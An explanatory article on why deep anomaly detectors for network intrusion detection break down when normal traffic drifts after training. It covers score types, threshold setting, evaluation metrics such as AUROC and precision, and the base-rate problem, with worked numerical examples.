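# Why deep anomaly detectors fail when the data change after training, with network intrusion detection as the main case

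## How a deep anomaly detector decides what is normal

Anomaly detection is the task of finding items that differ markedly from most of the data, such as purchases on a stolen card, a faulty machine part, or an intruder's connection to a company network. A deep anomaly detector does this with a neural network trained on normal or mostly normal data. The network gives each new item an anomaly score, with higher scores for more unusual items. The detector raises an alarm when a score exceeds a fixed threshold.

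This works as long as normal data stay as they were during training, but often they don't. People change their habits, administrators install new software, and traffic that would have looked odd last year becomes routine. Network intrusion detection, the search for attacks in network traffic, is well suited to studying this problem because there are recordings of real traffic that span up to ten years.

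### Why defenders train on normal traffic

The older way to catch intruders is to write down what known attacks look like. Snort, an open-source tool, compares each packet with a list of patterns, called signatures. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a web request that contains the location of a Linux password file. A signature can be written only after someone has encountered the attack and analysed it. Even then, it may fail because encryption hides the contents it has to match.

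A classifier trained on examples of both attacks and normal traffic needs labelled attacks, which are scarce because experts have to label the traffic by hand. Automating that work would require a tool that can already recognise attacks, which is the detector they are trying to build. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) add in *Kitsune* that normal traffic differs from one network to the next, and that nobody can expect to collect every possible kind of malicious traffic in a training set. In anomaly detection more generally, labelled anomalies, where they exist, usually cover too few of the ways an item can be anomalous, according to Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*.

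Normal traffic is plentiful, so a detector can be trained on it alone. Han, Wang and colleagues call this "zero-positive" learning in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*. It needs no attack examples, and in principle it can flag an attack that no analyst has seen before. But the detector relies entirely on its description of normal traffic, so any error in that description leads to false alarms or missed attacks.

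### From packets to a feature vector

A single network connection illustrates the steps a detector follows. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) includes a few sample records from Kyoto-2006+, a dataset covering ten years of traffic to decoy machines at Kyoto University. In one record, a client connects to a mail server, sends some data and disconnects.

A network connection is a series of packets travelling in both directions. Monitoring software groups them into a flow, which is a summary record of one connection. Packets belong to the same flow if they share five things (source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol) and fall within the same period. The record keeps totals such as duration and bytes sent, but not the packets' contents. Despite this loss, encryption, privacy rules and traffic volume are pushing the field towards flow records,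 according to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026). Some systems still work with individual packets. Kitsune, for example, computes 115 statistics for each packet, covering its sender and its conversation over windows from a tenth of a second to a minute.

The mail record has 14 features. Its service is SMTP, the mail protocol, and its status flag shows that the connection opened and closed properly. Dragoi and colleagues sort durations and byte counts into 233 bins that widen as the values grow. This connection falls into bins 16, 82 and 57, which under their binning rule correspond to roughly 4 seconds, 2,500 to 2,700 bytes sent and 230 to 250 bytes returned. Other features describe the surrounding traffic, such as how many recent connections ended in errors.

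A neural network needs all of this as a feature vector, which is a list of numbers on comparable scales. A category such as "SMTP" can become a column that holds a 1 or a 0. The designer also has to decide what to leave out. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) discards addresses, ports and timestamps, keeps 82 numeric features, and calculates the rescaling from the training flows only.

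### Three families of score

Detectors differ in how they use the feature vector. In *When Normality Shifts*, Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) divide detectors for tabular data into four groups. One group estimates how densely the normal data lie around an item. The other three matter most for deep detectors.

An autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. The anomaly score is the rebuilding error. Kitsune uses the root mean squared error, which for an input $x$ with $n$ features and a rebuilt version $y$ is

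$$s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}.$$

This example uses only the three binned features of the mail connection. Dividing each bin number by 232, the highest, gives the input (0.07, 0.35, 0.25). If an autoencoder rebuilt this as (0.08, 0.33, 0.26), which are invented numbers, the score would be 0.014. If the same connection had sent 300 megabytes, the second input value would be 0.88. An autoencoder trained on ordinary mail might rebuild that input as (0.10, 0.45, 0.27), giving a score of 0.25.

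A one-class detector encloses the normal data in a region. In a common deep version, a neural network maps each flow to a point, and training pulls the points for normal flows towards a centre. The anomaly score of a new flow is the distance from its point to that centre.

A self-supervised detector gets its training task from the data, without labels. For example, a neural network might learn to predict the number of bytes sent from the other features. The anomaly score measures how badly the network does the task. DeepLog, a detector for computer logs that Han and colleagues use in their experiments, predicts the next event in a log. It outputs a probability, and a low probability is suspicious, so the sign must be flipped for a higher score to mean a more unusual item.

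### Setting the threshold

An anomaly score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores the same detector gives normal data. One autoencoder may produce errors around 0.01 on normal traffic and another errors around 0.5, so a score of 0.25 would be high for the first but not for the second. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly through probability. If $p^+(x)$ is the density of normal data at $x$, then $x$ is an anomaly when $p^+(x) \le \tau$ for some small $\tau$. Defenders rarely know $p^+$ for network traffic, so in practice they work from the scores.

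The threshold is set at a high percentile of the scores that the network gives to normal flows held out of training. Holding these flows out matters because a network tends to give lower scores to flows it trained on, so a threshold based on those would be too low. With 10,000 held-out flows and the 99.9th percentile, ten flows score above the threshold. If later normal traffic resembles the held-out flows, about one normal flow in a thousand will raise an alarm. Zaro uses 20,000 held-out normal flows and the 99th percentile, which allows for false alarms on 1% of normal traffic.

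The right percentile depends on how many false alarms the analysts can tolerate. The advice given with *X-SPUR* (2026), a detector for the Ethernet networks inside cars, is that a domain expert should choose the percentile to suit the deployment. Its benchmark results, however, use the 99.94th percentile because that value gave the best F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) on the test set. A defender has no labelled test attacks and so cannot tune the threshold this way. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) count tuning thresholds on test data as one form of a common pitfall. They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper.

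The false-alarm rate also depends on the amount of held-out data. Some detectors set the threshold at the highest score among $N$ held-out normal items. If a new normal item comes from the same source, each of the $N+1$ scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new item raises a false alarm with probability $1/(N+1)$. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) point out in *Where the Numbers Come From* that the sample size then determines the false-alarm rate, which nobody has chosen. In one of their tests, on records of processes and files on a computer, they shrank the held-out set without changing the model or the test scores, and the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. A threshold set at a percentile is more stable, but not by much if the sample is small, because with 1,000 held-out flows the 99.9th percentile depends on the one or two highest scores.

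### Four measures on ten flows

The table lists ten invented flows, four of them attacks, with scores from two detectors. Both detectors have a threshold of 0.30.

| Flow | What it really is | Score from detector A | Score from detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | 0.91 (alarm) | 0.06 |
| 2 | normal | 0.74 (alarm) | 0.55 (alarm) |
| 3 | attack | 0.62 (alarm) | 0.19 |
| 4 | attack | 0.48 (alarm) | 0.41 (alarm) |
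| 5 | normal | 0.33 (alarm) | 0.37 (alarm) |
| 6 | normal | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 7 | attack | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 8 | normal | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 9 | normal | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 10 | normal | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. Detector A catches three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal flows that raise an alarm, here two of six, or 33%. A rate this high would be unworkable on a real network, but a ten-flow example is too small to show a realistic one. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. Detector A raises five alarms and three are attacks, so its precision is 60%. Precision affects analysts most directly, because it determines how much of their working day they spend on false alarms.

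All three numbers change when the threshold moves, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal flow. Four attacks and six normal flows make 24 pairs. Under detector A, flow 1 outscores all six normal flows, flows 3 and 4 outscore five each, and flow 7 outscores three. The attack scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 79%. AUROC takes in every possible threshold, including ones that no operator would use, so Zaro warns that it can stay high while a detector misses most attacks at a realistic false-alarm rate.

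Detector B does worse than random scoring, which would give an AUROC of about 50%. It ranks the attack as more anomalous than the normal flow in only 8 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 33%, so it mostly rates attacks as *more* normal than normal flows. Its false-alarm rate is 33%, the same as detector A's, but it catches only one attack in four. Only one of its three alarms is real, a smaller share than the 40% expected from picking flows at random. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 67%, but a defender without labelled attacks cannot tell that the ranking is reversed. Dragoi and colleagues also report AUROCs below 50% on real traffic, in the last years of the Kyoto data.

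### The assumption, and why a random split cannot test it

Autoencoders, one-class detectors and self-supervised detectors differ in what they score, but all of them assume that normal data at test time come from the same distribution as normal data in training:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x \mid \text{normal}) = P_{\text{test}}(x \mid \text{normal}).$$

Huang and colleagues call this assumption rigid and say that all existing methods rely on it. Both the network and the threshold depend on it. The network learned to rebuild, enclose or predict only the training data, and a threshold set for "one false alarm in a thousand" achieves that rate only if new normal flows score like the held-out ones. Han and colleagues list new software patches, devices and protocols as ordinary events that can violate the assumption, none of which involves an attacker.

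Rimmer and colleagues list further conditions for a useful detector, including that the training traffic contains no attacks and that attacks look different from normal traffic. They doubt that real networks meet these either. But even if a network meets them all when the detector is installed, the detector could still fail a year later because normal traffic has changed.

The usual laboratory test would not reveal this, because the researcher shuffles one dataset before splitting it into training and test parts. Shuffling spreads Monday's traffic and Friday's traffic over both parts, so both have the same distribution. The false-alarm rate on the test part will therefore be close to its target however quickly the network was changing. Nearly identical flows from the same session can also end up in both parts. Arp and colleagues call this neglect of time order temporal snooping. *How Benchmarks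 and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of detectors that work on host activity, where random splits mix future behaviour into the training data.

Zaro compared random and time-ordered splits on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset with five days of captured traffic. With a random split, the false-alarm rate came within 0.1 percentage points of the 1% target. Training on the earliest 70% of the traffic and testing on the latest 30% raised it to between 1.4% and 1.6%. The detectors were classifiers trained on labelled attacks, so the result is only weak evidence of how far an autoencoder's scores would move. But the threshold was set on held-out normal flows, as described above, and it produced roughly 50% more false alarms than planned within one week of traffic. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found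 a similar effect in a related task, identifying the kind of traffic a connection carries. Random splitting raised measured accuracy by at least 3.5% over splitting by time.

Splitting by time helps only if the data cover a long enough period. Five days of traffic cannot show how a detector would perform over five years. Dragoi and colleagues use the Kyoto recording, which is long enough for a proper comparison. They train on traffic from 2006 to 2010 and test separately on other traffic from those years, on traffic from 2011 to 2013, and on traffic from 2014 to 2015. The first test corresponds to the ordinary random split, so a detector can pass it even if the assumption fails on later traffic.

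## What can change after training

Traffic from 2015 can differ from traffic from 2010 because people use the network differently, because attackers have new methods, or simply because there are more attacks. A formula helps to separate these causes. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, treat unlabelled data as a mixture of normal items and anomalies. For network traffic, this gives

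$$P(x) = (1-\pi)\,P(x \mid \text{normal}) + \pi\,P(x \mid \text{attack}),$$

where $x$ is the feature vector of a flow and $\pi$ is the attack rate, the share of all flows that are attacks. It is as if someone tossed a biased coin for every flow, which came up "attack" with probability $\pi$, and then drew the flow from the matching distribution. The defender sees the flows but not the coin.

The formula requires attacks to have a probability distribution. Dietterich (2016) treats this as an assumption and gives repeated instances of known machine failures as an example where it applies. But attackers choose their methods, partly in response to the defences they meet, so $P(x \mid \text{attack})$ describes only what they did in a particular period.

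### Four changes

Normal-data drift is a change in $P(x \mid \text{normal})$. A new attack type, one absent from the data used to build, tune or test the detector, changes $P(x \mid \text{attack})$. The mix of known attacks can also change $P(x \mid \text{attack})$, for example if password guessing grows from a tenth of all attacks to half. Label shift is a change in $\pi$ while both of these distributions stay the same. It affects precision but not the detection rate or the false-alarm rate.

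The fourth kind of change is that the correct label for the same input can change. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) gives the example of peer-to-peer traffic, which a military site may forbid and a university may consider normal. Suppose peer-to-peer traffic makes up 5% of a company's flows and attacks make up another 0.1%, and the company then bans peer-to-peer services. The flows stay the same, so $P(x)$ does too. But the peer-to-peer flows now count as anomalous, so $\pi$ rises from 0.1% to 5.1% and both conditional distributions change. No detector can infer the ban from the traffic, so someone has to supply that information.

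| Change | What changes in the formula | Example | Does $P(x)$ change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-data drift | $P(x \mid \text{normal})$ | A new backup service | Yes |
| New attack type | $P(x \mid \text{attack})$ | Intruders exploit a newly found flaw | Yes, but only slightly if attacks are rare |
| Label shift | $\pi$ | Twice as many attacks of the same kinds | Yes, but only slightly if attacks are rare |
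| New label for the same input | Which flows count as attacks | A ban on peer-to-peer services | No |

Real networks rarely change in one way at a time. Dragoi and colleagues show, for example, that both normal traffic and attacks changed over the ten years of the Kyoto recording. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) wrote in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that simultaneous changes in the class shares and in what each class looks like were impossible to solve at the time.

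### Covariate shift and "concept drift"

Covariate shift, in the strict sense, means that $P(x)$ changes while $P(\text{attack} \mid x)$, the probability that a flow with features $x$ is an attack, stays the same for every $x$. Normal-data drift may or may not satisfy this. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{attack} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\,P(x \mid \text{attack})}{P(x)}.$$

Suppose that one flow in 1,000 is an attack, and that one attack in 10 and one normal flow in 10,000 are large uploads at night. About half of these uploads are then attacks. The company then installs a backup service, and one normal flow in 100 becomes a large night-time upload. The attackers have done nothing new and the rules are the same, but $P(\text{attack} \mid x)$ for these uploads has fallen from about 50% to about 1%, so this is not covariate shift. It would be covariate shift if attacks never looked like normal traffic,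 because $P(\text{attack} \mid x)$ would then be 0 or 1 for each kind of flow, both before and after the change.

Many papers use the term "covariate shift" less carefully. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of it and found that one required $P(y \mid x)$ to change (where $y$ is the label), while others required it to stay the same. They chose the definition in which it stays the same, but their own example of a harmful covariate shift doesn't fit that definition. They move the bell curve of one class closer to the other, and the best boundary between the classes moves. That boundary depends only on $P(y \mid x)$, so $P(y \mid x)$ must have changed. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, use the term for changes in "style" features that don't affect whether an item is anomalous.

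Moreno-Torres and colleagues also restrict the terms by cause and effect. They use covariate shift only when the features determine the class, and label shift (which they call prior probability shift) only when the class determines the features, as a disease determines its symptoms. Intrusion detection fits both descriptions, because an attacker's intention shapes the features of a flow, and a site's policy can also make a flow with certain features a violation.

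"Concept drift" is an even looser term. Some researchers use it only for a change in $P(y \mid x)$. In *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) define it as any change in the joint distribution of traffic and labels, including changing user behaviour, service updates and new attack strategies. All four changes in the table are concept drift by this definition, so the term doesn't help a defender decide what to do.

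### Four cases that test the definitions

The backup service's traffic is normal-data drift, even though it may look like data theft. Large transfers are a well-known source of harmless anomalies. Gates and Taylor cite a study that found eight classes of anomaly in network traffic. They consider only four of these potentially malicious, and very large exchanges between two machines are not among them.

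When staff start to work from home, they may do the same work later in the day and over remote connections, which is also normal-data drift. Carvalho and colleagues describe a similar case in banking, where a detector trained mostly on transactions from business hours might come to rely on the time of day. It could then flag honest customers who are active at night and miss fraud at noon. Home working can also change the correct label of a remote login, if the company used to forbid remote logins. Even if the company always allowed them, a remote login is now weaker evidence of an attack, because an intruder with a stolen password is harder to tell from an employee at home.

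A surge in DNS traffic (the lookups that turn website names into addresses) is harder to classify because its cause may not be visible. A browser update may trigger more lookups, which would be normal-data drift. An intruder may be smuggling out data inside lookups, which would be a new attack type or more of an old one. On a public holiday, DNS may make up a larger share of traffic because people browse less while automatic lookups continue. If the lookups look like earlier ones and the detector scores each flow in isolation, the surge doesn't change their scores. But many detectors also use features such as the number of recent connections, so the surrounding traffic can make an ordinary lookup unusual.

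In a flood attack, attackers send so much traffic that a service becomes unavailable. Suppose a network usually has 10,000 flows an hour, ten of them attacks, and a flood adds 90,000 attack flows. The attack rate rises from 0.1% to about 90%, but this is probably not a pure label shift, because most attack flows now come from the flood, which changes $P(x \mid \text{attack})$. Legitimate connections may also time out because of the congestion, which would change $P(x \mid \text{normal})$.

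### Does a change in P(x) alone do harm?

Han and colleagues define normality shift as a change in $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$ for normal data. They concentrate on changes in $P(y \mid x)$ and set aside changes in $P(x)$, which they say do not lower a model's performance. But changes in $P(x)$ can lower performance when data become common in a region that was absent from the detector's training data.

For an anomaly score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$, the false-alarm rate is

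$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \int_{s(x)>\tau} P(x \mid \text{normal})\,dx.$$

If normal flows move into the region where $s(x)>\tau$, the false-alarm rate rises, even if the correct label of every input stays the same. Suppose a company has always allowed 50-gigabyte uploads and attackers never make them, but the training data contain none. The detector gives such uploads scores above the threshold. If a backup service then starts to make them and they become 5% of normal flows, the false-alarm rate goes from 0.1% to about 5.1%.

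The claim does hold for a detector that judges every possible input correctly, even those unlike any it has seen. It also holds when data move between regions that the detector already handles equally well, as in a surge of ordinary DNS lookups that all score low. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) similarly notes that some covariate and label shifts are benign and need no response. But new software and new working habits often produce flows unlike any in the training data. For such flows, even knowing that the change is a covariate shift doesn't help, because, as *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) explains, the covariate shift assumption puts no constraint on labels outside the region that the training data cover.

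Han and colleagues' method is better than their argument here, because it can detect the backup service, which their argument implies is harmless. OWAD, their system for finding and adapting to normality shift, compares the detector's outputs on old and new normal data. As long as the detector is fixed, the distribution of those outputs can change only if $P(x \mid \text{normal})$ changes.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

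Suppose 5% of this week's flows are large uploads to an address the network has never contacted, and the other 95% look like the training data. $P_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of the old normal data, and $C$ is the distribution of the uploads. A six-step argument shows that the defender cannot tell from these data whether the uploads are an attack.

1. The defender has the old normal data and this week's flows, without labels. This week's flows follow $P(x) = 0.95\,P_{\text{old}}(x) + 0.05\,C(x)$.
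2. The uploads may come from a new backup service. In that case there are no attacks, $\pi = 0$, and the normal data have drifted to the whole mixture.
3. The uploads may instead come from an intruder who is copying the company's files. In that case $\pi = 0.05$, the normal data have not changed, and $P(x \mid \text{attack}) = C(x)$.
4. $P(x)$ is the same in the backup world and the theft world, so the defender's data look the same in both.
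5. A detector's alarms depend only on its data, and perhaps on some random numbers. It therefore raises alarms on the same share $a$ of the uploads in both worlds.
6. In the backup world, the detector is wrong about a share $a$ of the uploads. In the theft world, it is wrong about a share $1-a$. The two shares add up to 1, so in at least one world it is wrong about half of the uploads or more.

A larger neural network or more unlabelled traffic would not help. Retraining every night would not help either, because step 5 applies to any procedure that uses only these data. Han and colleagues acknowledge that normal drift and real anomalies are not distinguishable in anomaly detection, which is why OWAD uses labels from analysts.

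The fourth step is probably the weakest, because a defender can often find out more, such as who owns the address or whether the IT department ordered a backup service. But this extra information serves the same purpose as a label. The argument also doesn't apply to shifts where the features rule out either theft or a backup, since there is then no ambiguity to resolve.

Unlabelled data cannot always show which kind of change has occurred. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two classes whose features follow two bell curves. Each curve has a 50% share of the training data, but the first has a 90% share of later data. This could be label shift, in which each class keeps its curve and the first class has become more common, or covariate shift, in which each input keeps its old class probabilities.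 At the point halfway between the curves, the probability of the first class is 90% under label shift and 50% under covariate shift. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, but a classifier's error rate differs, so no method can estimate it correctly in both. Without labels for the later data, a defender may therefore be unable to measure how badly a detector is doing. Estimating class shares is likewise an ill-posed problem unless one restricts how the data may have changed (Tasche, 2023).

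Blanchard and colleagues show that the attack rate remains undetermined even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of $P(x \mid \text{normal})$, because some attacks might look exactly like normal traffic. We can, however, estimate the *smallest* attack rate that would explain the data. In the example, that minimum is 5% if normal traffic has not changed and the uploads don't overlap with it. The theft world is then the only one left. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that, provided the data contain some attacks, unlabelled data can lead to the best possible detector whatever those attacks look like, as long as normal traffic has not changed. Normal-data drift violates this last condition. If the uploads are in fact backups, the same calculation will still give a minimum attack rate of 5%.

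### Assumptions that could break the tie

**Attacks are rare.** According to *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025), anomalies across applications have in common that they are rare and differ from the rest of the data. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005), Steinwart, Hush and Scovel give a related definition, that anomalies are not concentrated, and say that some assumption of this kind is necessary when the data have no labels. Under this assumption, a large, dense cluster would be benign, so the uploads would be backups. Blanchard and colleagues assume instead that normal data stay the same, so they would take the same cluster as evidence of an attack.

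The assumption that attacks are rare fails during flooding attacks. Leung and Leckie (2005), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection*, warn that their detector has difficulty with these attacks because the attack items are often about as numerous as the normal ones. The assumption can also fail on an ordinary day. Gates and Taylor cite logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which 138 outside machines each scanned 25,000 or more of the laboratory's addresses in one day. These scans produced about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections, though whether scans count as attacks depends on the site's policy.

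The speed of a change does not reliably show whether it is benign. A defender who accepts slow changes as normal and investigates sudden ones would waste time on a harmless backup service that starts at full volume on its first night, but could miss an intruder who increases the volume of stolen data by 2% a week, doubling it in about eight months. Zha and colleagues note that either benign behaviour or adaptive attackers may cause traffic to deviate gradually, and that attackers may imitate benign changes.

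Many repairs assume, in some form, that new conditions resemble old ones. Huang and colleagues update their detector on the new items that it confidently scores as normal. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection Under Distribution Shift*, bring old and new normal images closer together in the network's internal representation, to cope with changes such as new lighting. The assumption is plausible for a photograph of the same object under a different lamp, but less so for the backup service, whose flows may look more like data theft than like last month's traffic. An intruder who imitates ordinary web browsing, meanwhile, would pass as normal.

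Carvalho and colleagues make the assumption more precise by separating the features that determine whether an item is anomalous from those that only reflect its surroundings. In their example, each point has three coordinates. The first two are equal and between 0 and 1 in normal points, while the third records the environment and is 0 in every training point. A detector that ignores the third coordinate will correctly accept the point (1, 1, 1) and reject (1, 2, 1). But the designer can't tell from the training points alone that this coordinate is irrelevant, and needs data from several environments or knowledge of the subject. In a network, even the time of day is hard to classify, because it may matter for a login but not for a backup.

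A detector can fail on new data even when the new inputs are statistically close to the old ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem in which the two sets of inputs are close and covariate shift holds, but a learner that adapts to the new data still has an error above 50% with high probability. In this case, no single rule works well on both the old and new data. A defender needs labels for the new data to check whether such a rule exists.

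**Some labels are available.** Labels are the most direct solution because they supply the missing information. If all the uploads have the same cause, one correct label is enough, but it may be difficult to get. Gates and Taylor doubt that overworked administrators have the time, ability or interest to identify unknown anomalies when they already have plenty of known threats to handle. The uploads may also have different causes. Suppose 495 of 500 uploads are backups and five are thefts. An analyst who checks 20 at random has about an 81% chance of seeing only backups, and might then approve all 500.

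## Fixed thresholds and rare attacks

A detector can become unusable even if it still scores nearly every attack above nearly every normal flow. The defender set its threshold using old normal data, so if normal scores later rise a little, false alarms can multiply even though the ranking hardly changes. Because attacks are rare, false alarms soon far outnumber real ones.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

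Suppose that a detector's scores for normal flows follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and that its scores for attacks follow N(5,1). A threshold of 3.09 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 97%. The difference between a random attack's score and a random normal flow's score has mean 5 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 99.98\%,$$

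where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) is below $z$.

New software then raises the mean normal score by 1. The false-alarm rate rises to $1-\Phi(2.09)$, or about 1.8%, so a million normal flows a day now produce about 18,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. AUROC only falls to $\Phi(4/\sqrt{2})$, or about 99.8%, because the share of wrongly ranked pairs is still small even after growing about elevenfold.

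| Change in mean scores | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 97% | 99.98% |
| Normal flows up by 1 | 1.8% | 97% | 99.8% |
| Normal flows up by 2 | 14% | 97% | 98.3% |
| Normal flows and attacks up by 1 | 1.8% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Normal flows and attacks down by 1 | 0.002% | 82% | 99.98% |

A defender is least likely to notice the change in the last row. False alarms almost disappear, which looks like an improvement, but the share of missed attacks rises from 3% to 18%.

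Detection can fall much further on real flow data. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested models on traffic from a later period. Two of them kept an AUROC of 84% to 86% but detected only 8% of attacks at the old thresholds. A third model, which used only entropy features, fell to an AUROC of 65%, so a new threshold alone would have helped it less.

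Resetting the threshold has drawbacks even when the ranking is good. In the second row of the table, a threshold of 4.09 would bring the false-alarm rate back to 0.1%, but the detection rate would fall from 97% to 82%. The defender would also need recent flows known to be normal.

As Zaro warned, a detector can have a high AUROC but a low detection rate, even without drift. *RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) scores each time window of a log by comparing its mix of event types with the usual mix. On logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer, Ahmed reports an AUROC of 98.3%, but a detection rate of only 21% at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. These figures can't describe the same set of scores. The measured false-alarm rate was 4.6%, so 4.6% of normal windows scored higher than the 79% of anomalous windows that raised no alarm. At least 3.6% of pairs of one normal and one anomalous window were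 therefore ranked wrongly, which limits AUROC to 96.4%. The likely explanation is that Ahmed took the usual mix from the first half of the log for the AUROC test and from the second half for the alarm test. Zaro's warning still holds, because a detector that misses 79% of anomalies could have an AUROC of about 96%, which would look excellent.

### Why rare attacks make false alarms so costly

Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Out of $N$ flows, $\pi N$ are attacks, and $d\pi N$ of these raise an alarm. The other $(1-\pi)N$ flows are normal and raise $f(1-\pi)N$ false alarms. Precision is therefore

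$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

On a network with a million flows a day, 100 of them attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises 90 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones a day, a precision of about 8%. Catching every attack would raise precision only to about 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

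A fall in precision doesn't by itself mean that the detector has got worse. Precision drops to 0.9% if attacks fall to ten a day, but also if attacks stay at 100 and the false-alarm rate rises to 1%. In the first case, analysts have about 1,009 alarms to check, slightly fewer than before. In the second, they have about 10,000.

Axelsson (1999) applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. If a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

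Axelsson imagines a site with a couple of dozen users, where two intrusions a day each affect ten of a million daily log records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate but a 70% detection rate, 58% of alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, about 2% are real even with perfect detection.

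It is less clear how many false alarms analysts will tolerate. In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and turned to studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and ships. Axelsson concluded from these that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

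The argument depends on whether one counts flows or incidents, because precision can differ a lot between the two. Axelsson concedes that the assumption of ten records per intrusion fits less well when a detector looks for someone using a stolen account. Such an intruder may leave many traces, and the defender needs to catch only one. If an intruder makes 50 flows and each has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 99.5%. The defender could then raise the threshold to reduce false alarms and still have a good chance of catching the intruder. False alarms also come in groups, and an analyst may be able to dismiss 500 alarms from the same backup job at once. But the basic problem remains if harmless oddities are much more common than intrusions, which seems likely on most networks.

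### Why AUROC ignores the attack rate

AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random normal flow, so pure label shift does not change it. Label shift does change precision and therefore the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over thresholds set at the attacks' scores.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give formulas that make the difference clear. Let $t$ be the score of a random attack, $F(t)$ the false-alarm rate with the threshold at $t$, and $A(t)$ the share of all flows that score above $t$. Then

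$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t[F(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{A(t)}\right].$$

The attack rate, $\pi$, appears in the second formula but not the first. It also affects the second formula through $A(t)$, because a change in the mix of attacks and normal flows changes how many flows score above $t$.

The ten flows that detector A scored in the earlier table illustrate this. The four attacks rank first, third, fourth and seventh, so precision at their scores is 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, which gives an AUPRC of about 75%. Suppose each normal flow appears ten times instead of once. The attack rate falls from 40% to about 6%. Precision at the four attacks becomes 1/1, 2/12, 3/13 and 4/34, so AUPRC falls to about 38%. At the threshold of 0.30, precision falls from 60% to 13%. AUROC is still 79%, because the attack scores higher in 190 of the 240 attack-normal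 pairs.

AUPRCs from two years with different attack rates are therefore not directly comparable. A drop in AUPRC may mean that normal traffic has drifted, or only that attacks have become rarer. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring detection and false-alarm rates in each year, then calculating precision for both years at the same attack rate.

McDermott and colleagues show that the rarity of one class is not by itself a good reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC, although many researchers recommend AUPRC on that basis. Correcting a wrongly ranked pair of neighbouring scores raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair falls in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more when the pair is near the top. AUPRC therefore suits analysts who can check only the highest-scoring flows, but is less suitable when a missed attack would do far more harm than a false alarm.

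### Calibrated scores

Han and colleagues' system, OWAD, converts anomaly scores to a fixed scale. When a detector gives more unusual items higher scores, OWAD replaces each score with the share of old normal items that score no higher. In a talk, they gave the example of outputs of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The conversion keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't improve the ranking.

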